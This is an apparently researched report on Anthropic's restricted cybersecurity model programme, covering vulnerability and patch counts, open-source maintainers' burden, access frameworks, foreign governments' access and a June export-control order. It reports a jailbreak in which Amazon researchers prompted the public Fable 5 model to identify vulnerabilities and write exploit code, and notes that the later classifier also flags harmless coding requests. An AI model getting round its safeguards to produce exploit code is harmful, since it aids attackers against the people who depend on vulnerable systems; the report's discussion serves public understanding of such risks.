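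Anthropic also publishes a ledger of its findings, which meets part of Schneier's demand. Each entry has a hash, a code computed from the full description of a flaw. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. Until then, outsiders can't use the hash to tell whether the flaw is real or serious.

Patrick Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixed flaws in the November ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, so Garrity's count may omit recent patches. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when he checked it around the start of September, more than 45 days earlier,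 so the waiting period does not seem to explain the whole difference.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings reviewed by outside firms were valid. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Some of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a finding as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer does not intend to fix it. The 94.2% is therefore evidence that Claude seldom reports flaws that don't exist, but a duplicate report of a real flaw gives the maintainer nothing new to repair. Anthropic lowered several of its totals in November after finding many duplicates among its reports.

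### Maintainers' time

Many open-source projects depend on a few unpaid people. OpenSSL's security team used to get about nine reports and enquiries a month but was getting roughly 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so one person who received ten at once and fixed them in turn could have months of work.

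For a long time, maintainers mainly complained that AI reports were wrong. Curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of poor submissions. Reports have since become much better, but this creates a different problem because maintainers can't ignore a report that describes a real bug.

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects and sends the results to maintainers without human review. This removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the findings, so the company intends the service for teams that already keep up with their serious reports. Projects can pause the service, and unvalidated findings carry no 90-day deadline.

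Penetration testers checked 97 high- or critical-rated findings from an early version. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)).

Curl received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities on 5 November, nearly all of which the scanner had rated low. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was the one that had the problem backwards. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities. He noted that curl had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix when he wrote, and he was considering leaving the programme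 if later reports were as trivial.

The developers of the encryption library wolfSSL had a similar experience but were more pleased with it. Only two of the 74 reports they received were false, and five led to entries in the public database of vulnerabilities, according to iXBT's *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026). Stenberg himself had earlier credited the scanner with helping to find one of curl's most serious flaws in years. Developers may have to read dozens of minor reports to find one that serious.

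Some companies have offered engineers as well as more scanning. In May, IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find vulnerabilities and deliver tested patches. Chainguard, which supplies secured open-source software, is providing 100 engineers and wants to maintain projects that nobody else looks after. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme meant to create the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order called for. These efforts address the shortage directly, but engineers who are new to a project need time to learn its code before they can write safe patches.

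Maintainers can also remove risk without fixing each flaw separately. Anthropic used Claude to search 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes one case in OpenSSH, where anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. After the developers' fix, people who had not logged in could no longer reach about 20% of the code. This protects users from any flaws in that code, including ones nobody has found.

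Rewriting old software in a language that prevents memory errors is another option, but for some projects the benefit would be limited. Stenberg estimates that such a language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed between January and mid-November 2026.

### Organisations that repair their own code

A company that scans its own software can change it without an outsider's permission, and the people who receive the reports are paid to deal with them. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox vulnerabilities attributed to Mythos Preview in a single release, Firefox 150. It rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

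Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Across all the Glasswing partners, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the first weeks. Anthropic did not say how many of these flaws, or of Cloudflare's bugs, the partners had fixed, so only the Firefox figure measures repairs.

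In the three weeks before the May update, businesses used Anthropic's Claude Security product with Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. In the open-source programme, maintainers had patched 97 flaws since Anthropic began scanning with Mythos Preview a few months earlier. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses fixing their own code, while volunteers had to work through coordinated disclosure.

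These figures suggest that, for many flaws, who can change the code matters more than which model finds the problem. A company with a public model and its own engineers may fix more flaws in a month than a volunteer project with an unreleased model and no spare time. The figures don't show that Opus 4.7 is the better model, because Anthropic gave no severity ratings for the 2,100 flaws, and some may have been trivial or easy to fix.

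### Does finding the flaws take an unreleased model?

Anthropic concedes that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated flaws and at exploiting them. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His post offers no test to support this, and settling the question would require the unpublished data he complains about.

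Firefox provides the strongest evidence for Anthropic's side. Mozilla's team began scanning the browser in February with the public Claude Opus 4.6, which went through nearly 6,000 files. The scan produced 112 reports, and Mozilla confirmed 22 of them as security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mythos Preview later found 271 flaws, after some of the easier ones were already gone. But the scans may have differed in scope and method, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models" with some of the work. Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen, so the gain was mainly in speed.

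Curl's experience suggests the opposite. Over eight to ten months, its developers had made 200 to 300 bug fixes with help from other AI tools, including Aisle's and OpenAI's. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Stenberg (2026) saw no evidence that the model was much better than the tools he already had. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that curl is only one project. Curl is also among the most heavily tested C programs, so there may have been little left for any model to find.

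Aisle's test of smaller public models is weak evidence here, because the models only reproduced flaws that Anthropic had already published. Schneier and Lie add that some models detect nearly every real bug but also report flaws in already corrected code (Schneier on Security). Such a model would find what Mythos finds, but people would have to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

A fair test would give a public model and an unreleased one the same budget, harness and untouched code, and have maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. None of these comparisons did that, but they still suggest that public models can find more real flaws than most organisations can quickly fix, and that Mythos Preview probably finds more than public models do in large, complicated programs such as Firefox.

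The flaws that public models can find are more urgent for defenders with limited time, because attackers can use those models today. A flaw that only an unreleased model can find becomes urgent when attackers get a comparable model. Early access is most useful to organisations that have already dealt with the flaws public tools report and have engineers free to fix more before attackers catch up.

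### Have there been fewer successful attacks?

No public evidence shows that early access has reduced the number of successful attacks. The available figures mostly count flaws and patches. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in its November release, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Attackers were reportedly using only one of them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported the following week that about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued across all software so far in 2026 were on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited.

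A VulnCheck report, which Garrity discussed on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), found that no more vulnerabilities were exploited in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, although the number published rose sharply. This is reassuring to anyone who expected AI to cause an immediate wave of attacks, but the data cover only about three months after the Glasswing announcement. The lack of growth may mean that defenders patched the dangerous flaws in time, that attackers were never interested in most of them, or that attackers were using new flaws that nobody had noticed yet.

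A count of exploited flaws is a poor measure of harm, because a flaw that attackers use against a thousand hospitals counts the same as one they use against a single company. In November attackers began exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in OpenSSH that let them log in to some systems with any sufficiently long password. A patch was available, and the US government gave its civilian agencies three days to install it, but hospitals and small companies had no such deadline.

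Anthropic reports one attack that Mythos Preview helped to stop. A criminal had taken over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls, and the model helped the bank detect and prevent a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank was a Glasswing partner, but stopping the transfer involved no software patch, and a public model might also have detected the fraud.

To measure the effect on attacks, researchers would need to compare break-ins at organisations with early access and similar ones without it, before and after April 2026. Mosk's study made this kind of comparison for how many flaws firms disclosed and how quickly they fixed them. Break-ins are harder to study because companies often keep them secret and may not discover them for months. Glasswing members also differ from other companies in ways that affect how often attackers succeed, since most had large security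 teams before they got the model.

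## Who is admitted and who is left out

Unlike most Glasswing members, many hospitals and volunteer projects have no security staff, and most of them had to wait for access. A laboratory that cannot admit everyone has to weigh the defenders who would use a model best against those who most need help. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a framework for this choice based on differential access.

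### The framework

The framework starts with the model. The more a model could help attackers, the fewer people should get it, and the institute describes three approaches along this scale:

- *Promote access*: the developer opens the capability to everyone, or encourages particular defenders to adopt it. This suits capabilities that attackers can already get elsewhere, for example from open-weight models.
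- *Manage access*: users get more of the capability as they prove more about who they are and what they need it for.
- *Deny by default*: only a few selected defenders get the capability. The institute reserves this for extreme cases, such as a model that gives ordinary criminals the skills of a state's hackers, or one that exploits flaws so quickly that coordinated disclosure stops working.

Some defenders get access even under "deny by default", because if nobody had the capability, defenders would be unprepared when an attacker stole the model or built a similar one. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was close to this approach, and its three tiers from October are a form of managed access.

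The developer then rates possible recipients on two criteria. *Criticality* is how much harm a successful attack on the organisation would cause, including harm to everyone who depends on its products. *Maturity* is how safely and how soon the organisation could use the capability, given its staff, security and record of handling incidents.

The institute uses these criteria to distinguish three kinds of defender. *Keystone defenders*, such as the makers of operating systems, are critical and mature. *Low-maturity critical actors*, such as many power and water companies, run essential services with old equipment and few AI specialists. *Force multipliers*, such as independent security researchers, are less critical but can find flaws in software that many others use. The first two groups have priority. Force multipliers would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous,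 because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

For three typical defenders, the framework leads to roughly these results:

| Defender | Promote access | Manage access | Deny by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system vendor | Uses the model | Gets the fullest access | Is among the few admitted |
| Volunteer-run library | Uses the model | Gets partial access after checks | Receives reports from others who scan its code |
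| Small hospital | May use the model, but needs help | Relies on a security company with access | Receives its suppliers' patches |

The case for giving software vendors early access is easy to make. Windows, for example, runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, and Microsoft has engineers to fix its flaws and a system for delivering the patches.

It is harder to decide whether to admit the volunteers who maintain an open-source library. The library may be critical, because thousands of other programs can contain its code, and its maintainers know that code better than anyone. But a volunteer project cannot do background checks on contributors, some of whom use pseudonyms. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in the compression library XZ Utils, hidden by a contributor who had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust. A laboratory that gave such a project its most dangerous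 model could also be giving it to an attacker. It is safer for someone else to run the model and send the maintainers reports, although this adds to the reports they already struggle to handle.

The hospital's criticality is hard to measure. A successful attack could kill patients, but the institute judges criticality partly by market share and number of users, and a single small hospital scores low on both. Together, though, a country's hospitals are plainly critical. For defenders who lack staff, the institute advises working through their suppliers, such as a company that monitors many hospitals' networks at once. For the most dangerous models, it also suggests a testing service, in which a trusted operator, such as a government, would use the model to attack the hospital's network with permission and give the hospital the results. The hospital would not use the model itself, but it would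 still need money and staff to fix what the test found.

### The case for a small group

Only the owner of a piece of software can fix it for everyone who uses it. If a thousand hospitals searched Windows with Mythos Preview and found the same flaw, Microsoft would receive a thousand reports of a problem that one patch would fix. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Few organisations own this shared code, so a small early-access programme can reach many of them.

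Some partners have fixed more flaws since they got access. Anthropic reported in its May update that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. It is hard to tell from these numbers how dangerous the flaws were. Customers benefit by installing the updates and don't need the model themselves.

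Protecting a large supplier's network also protects its customers. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 organisations received the update.

The other argument for a small group is secrecy. Suppose each member organisation has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider reach the model. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 22% with 50 members and 63% with 200. To keep the risk at 63% with 100,000 members, each would have to be about 500 times less likely to leak. The 0.5% is only an illustration. A small group can also leak, as the known leak of Mythos Preview happened on the day of the announcement, when there were only about 50 members. Even 200 organisations could give 5,000 people access, if each used all 25 places that Anthropic's highest tier allows.

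A small membership also does nothing against a thief who takes the weights from the laboratory itself.

### What repairs by large suppliers miss

Attackers often get in through misconfigurations, which suppliers' patches won't fix. The institute looked at five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and judged misconfiguration to be the main or only problem in all of them. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the intruders used a remote login that did not require a second factor. In the 2020 attacks on Israeli water systems, controls that staff could reach over the internet had weak authentication.

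The institute chose these cases as examples, so they do not show how common the problem is. They also do not show that the operators needed an unreleased model, since a public model or a simple checklist is enough to find a login without a second factor. But someone has to run the check inside each organisation's network, and a small utility may have nobody to do it.

Custom software has the same problem, because the organisation that commissioned it may be the only one with the code. Scanning Windows won't find the flaws in a hospital's own booking system. Figures that Anthropic published in October suggest that much of the searching has taken place inside members' own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and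 July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October.

The partners' total is more than twenty times as large, even though it comes from a survey of only some of them. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Some of the flaws the partners reported must have been in products that other people use, so outsiders benefit too, but the totals do not separate these from flaws in internal systems.

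Old equipment can stay vulnerable after someone finds a flaw in it. Some industrial controllers are decades old, and their operators may be unable to stop them for an update or may need approval for any change. If the manufacturer patches only the newer version, attackers can learn from the patch where to look in the old one. Finding more flaws in such equipment helps its operator only if the operator can replace it or disconnect it from the network.

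Uneven protection might also redirect attacks. A criminal group seeking a ransom can choose its victims, so it may turn to regional hospitals if banks become harder to break into. Patches to shared software also protect those hospitals, which limits the effect, but attackers could concentrate on custom systems and settings that the patches do not cover. It is unclear whether criminals have shifted in this way since April.

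### Two hundred members and hundreds of thousands of defenders

According to Anthropic, "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June 2026. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, the project had admitted at most one in a thousand of them.

This comparison understates the programme's effect, because a single member such as Apple protects an enormous number of people. Some of the hundreds of thousands of defenders may also need only a scanning product. But Anthropic had added about 150 members in eight weeks, and at that rate it would need about 200 years to reach 200,000. Serving that many defenders requires automated checks, products that contain the model, or a general release.

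The June expansion also included communications and hardware companies. Anthropic did not say how many members came from each industry, so it is hard to tell how well the programme covers any of them.

A major attack on most of the new members could affect an estimated 100 million people. An attack on a small hospital would affect far fewer, and so would an attack on many national companies. No EU country has 100 million inhabitants, so even an attack on a company that runs a whole country's power grid would affect fewer people than that if the harm stayed within the country. The estimate applied to most of the new members, so the rest could include organisations that are vital to one place.

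By October, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities could apply to Anthropic's verification programme. Most of them would enter at its lowest tier, Defense Access, and a test shows how much depends on the tier. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attacks, each with several stages, and let it try each one five times:

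| Access | Attempts that met a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A small firm with Defense Access will therefore be blocked most times it tries to run a realistic attack on its own network. An attacker who gets Defense Access by lying will face the same blocks, so Anthropic takes less risk by admitting many people to that tier.

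Defenders outside the programme can still use Anthropic's public models to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in source code they own. A hospital with its own programmers could do much more with these models than one that buys all its software and cannot see the code.

### Who should decide?

OpenAI objects to deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves," and that objection applies to any small group given access, however well chosen. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reported in May that the company's cybersecurity plan rejects limiting frontier models to a few approved partners.

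OpenAI's case depends on what attackers can get without its help. It wrote in April that attackers were already experimenting with AI. When it started its access programme, it expected several providers to offer capable models soon, including open-weight ones. If so, a strict limit holds back honest defenders for longer than it holds back attackers. The programme's first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large companies, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

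Anthropic answers that a general release also helps attackers, and the calculations by Landolt and colleagues support this concern. But OpenAI also restricts access, mostly through automated checks. If 100,000 people apply, one in a thousand is an attacker, and the checks catch 90% of the attackers, ten attackers still get in. OpenAI limits the damage they can do by reserving its most permissive models for users who have passed further checks, so it also decides who gets the most dangerous tools. At first, for example, US government agencies could not get GPT-5.4-Cyber.

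How much harm an admitted attacker could do depends on what else the attacker could use. In April 2026, an attacker inside Glasswing would have had a model more capable than any available to the public. By the end of September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good at building exploits, so access to Mythos Preview would have helped an attacker little. By then, the restriction no longer protected defenders who lacked access. The case for a small group is strongest when a model is new and weakens as comparable models spread. A laboratory can start with Anthropic's approach and move towards OpenAI's, as Anthropic did in October. It can then start again with a small group for a more capable model.

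### Which governments got access

Before the June expansion, the United Kingdom was the only foreign government known to have access to Mythos Preview, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times. Other governments had started asking for access soon after the announcement.

Japan got access to Mythos fairly quickly, with help from the American government. Its three largest banks met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 12 May, and the Japanese government also called on the United States to grant them access (*Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). Bessent told Japan that its government and financial institutions would have the model within two weeks (The Straits Times, *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*). It took three weeks, until 2 June, when Anthropic announced its expansion and Japan's finance minister,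 Satsuki Katayama, confirmed that the government and several financial institutions were among the new members (*Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Japan's major banks had already received GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI the week before.

The European Union waited longer for access. Anthropic offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May. The Financial Times counted ENISA among the recipients in June, but the agency had no access yet and was still negotiating the terms with Anthropic. They had not settled how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. White House restrictions on foreign access then complicated the talks. On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

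ENISA got this access three months after the release of Fable 5, the public model of the same class, so it had no head start. The Commission also said ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter said the British institute, one of the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos, had not received Mythos 5.1 either. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

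India's IT ministry and Nasscom, the software industry association, asked Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reported in June that several government agencies had received it. NDTV Profit's *Select Govt Agencies, Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* cited sources who put the number of Indian members in single digits, and the central bank was not yet one of them.

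Yet on 3 July the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said India was still negotiating access with the Americans. The June reports may have been premature, or the White House restrictions may have interrupted access. In the meantime, India was testing critical systems with other models, which Krishnan estimated could do 60% to 70% of the testing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). They might find a smaller share of the flaws, because the hardest ones may be in the part they can't test.

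By October, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, had access to Mythos but used it only for small experiments. An official told The Indian Express (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*) that the agency did not want to send large amounts of sensitive data to servers it did not control. The article also cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign agency that sends the model details of its weaknesses has to trust that no American agency will get them. Access on these terms may protect less sensitive systems while the most important ones stay untested.

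OpenAI also turned first to governments close to the United States. In April it began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) so that it could vet them for access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to an Axios report that Reuters could not verify (Newsmax (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he wants to offer Mythos to US allies. Other governments still receive patches for widely used software, but they have to search their own systems for flaws with other models.

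### Do large technology companies gain commercially?

Four of Glasswing's eleven launch partners had a financial interest in Anthropic. Amazon and Google were major investors, and Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $15 billion between them. These ties make it reasonable to suspect favouritism, but all four companies also make or run technology that many other organisations depend on, so the institute's criteria would have put them near the top anyway. Anthropic also admitted companies without such ties, including Apple and Cisco.

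Partners can gain commercially even if Anthropic chose them fairly. A company that fixes its flaws early can offer safer products than a competitor that has to wait. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they could learn what the new attacks looked like and adapt those products before smaller security firms had the model. Anthropic also gave participants credits to use the model. In June, it listed rewriting old software in safer languages among the model's uses, and that work can improve more than a product's security.

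Banks compete too, and JPMorganChase had the model about two months before Japan's largest banks. Katayama called it "unacceptable" for Japanese financial institutions to fall behind those of other countries in this field (Japan Today's *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*). A source quoted by Business Standard said Indian IT companies, which run software for clients around the world, could get limited access only if they formed small teams experienced in advanced AI work. That condition makes misuse less likely, but it favours companies already ahead in AI.

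It is hard to say how much money any partner has made from early access. Mosk's study of Glasswing companies measured how they disclosed and fixed flaws, not their sales or profits. Early access also gives partners many more patches to write and test, and customers may lose confidence in a product when they learn how many flaws it had. If partners share what they learn, as Anthropic asked, their advantage should shrink.

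Giving some companies a commercial advantage is hardest to avoid when admitting security companies. Small hospitals can benefit from a restricted model through a security company that protects many of them, but if a laboratory admits only one or two such companies, it gives those companies a product their competitors cannot match. The laboratory can reduce this advantage by admitting every security company that meets published requirements. Anthropic's October rules partly follow this approach for testing firms.

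## Who can refuse or withdraw access

A defender admitted to an access programme can later lose access to the model. The laboratory decides which model to offer, to whom, from what date, with which safeguards, at what price and for how long, and it can change most of these terms later. The US government also influences some of these decisions, and in June 2026 it ended access that Anthropic wanted to keep providing.

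### What binds a laboratory

The conditions Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their programmes mostly set out the user's duties. In return, Anthropic promises applicants little more than target times for some of its decisions. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to essential services, but a water company relying on that commitment would find it hard to enforce because it is so general.

Paying customers also have a contract, but contracts for online services usually let the supplier suspend an account, replace a product or end the service after giving notice. If a supplier breaks the contract, a court may take months to rule, which is too late for a security team in the middle of an attack.

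The agreements under which CAISI tests models are also voluntary. If a laboratory stopped handing over its models, CAISI could not compel it to resume, though other parts of the government could make the refusal expensive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Department of Defense labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic kept its restrictions, but the label cost it business with the department and its contractors.

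### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing members. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner and major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code that showed how to exploit one of them.

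Amazon told the government about the jailbreak, according to a person close to the White House cited in Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei had also resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

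At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed letter", which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department did not publish this letter, so defenders who lost the models had to learn the reasons from Anthropic and the press.

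### The reasons and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick expressed concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the jailbreak had prompted it. Semafor's source said another reason was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

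A jailbreak is fixed with better safeguards on Fable 5, while an intrusion into Mythos would require tighter control of accounts and networks. The technical fix Anthropic later described was for the jailbreak. Either the suspicion about China mattered less than Semafor's source believed, or the government and Anthropic dealt with it privately.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It repeated the exploit demonstration with eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded. If these tests were fair, blocking Fable 5 did not deny China the ability that Amazon had reported. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests.

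Another worry is that a method that reveals minor flaws today might help someone find a broader jailbreak later, which would give the public the skills of Mythos 5. The tests are a weaker answer to this worry. Anthropic said that government, British and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. It admitted that someone would probably find one eventually, but thought that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

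Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. He said the order followed the department's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments, according to S&P Global. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot tell what CAISI advised before the order, because officials had told it to stop publishing its assessments.

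### What defenders lost

Glasswing members lost access to Mythos 5 after three days, too soon for most to have built much work around it. Some could go back to Mythos Preview. Lutnick's letter named only "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", according to the Harvard Law Review. Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos confirmed that they still had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites Bloomberg. All of Anthropic's other public models also stayed available.

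ENISA, which was still negotiating access to Mythos, learned that it would not get it. The Next Web attributes the difference in treatment between ENISA and the American companies to the export rule. That is plausible, but the rule named only the two newer models, so it does not fully explain why a European agency could not use the older one. Anthropic may have expected the government to object. Anthropic did not explain how it decided which members kept the preview, so a member could not tell whether it would be the next to lose access.

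*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes the loss of access as a setback for American allies' cyber capabilities. Many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). Hendrix also cites Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

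Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed during the suspension, but the model by Landolt and colleagues gives a rough idea of the harm. In it, a defender takes an average of 10.2 weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch with Mythos Preview, and 13.2 weeks with Claude Opus 4.6. A team that uses the older model for 18 days therefore falls about four days behind, while a team that stops work loses all 18. By these estimates, having another model ready prevents most of the damage from a short interruption.

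### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained blocked. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

OpenAI began a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company considered optimal, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Defenders outside the approved groups therefore could not get either company's newest models for several days.

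The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Sobhan lists the conditions in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring back the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

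Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. Some users soon complained of new restrictions on coding tasks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Defenders who relied on the public model therefore regained access to a somewhat less useful tool.

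Some Glasswing members did not regain access immediately when the controls ended. Anthropic said in its 30 June announcement that it was still coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to more domestic and international partners. The long waits for India and ENISA suggest that the government could influence access even without a formal ban.

Anthropic's new commitments were mainly to the government. The company promised selected agencies expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the tests. If Anthropic breaks its promises, the government can restore the export controls. Other defenders have no comparable way to hold the company to its promises, although Anthropic called for a lasting, transparent process that would give them certainty about access.

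### Can the government treat access as an export?

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

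The department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also had to treat using the model over the internet as an export, although the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over such access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians, Germans and Russians.

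In the department's favour, export law has long covered sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States. Reddie explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that the order extends this idea to using a model. A rule that covered only the weights would also miss the main risk, because a foreign intelligence service can benefit from a model's answers without having a copy of it.

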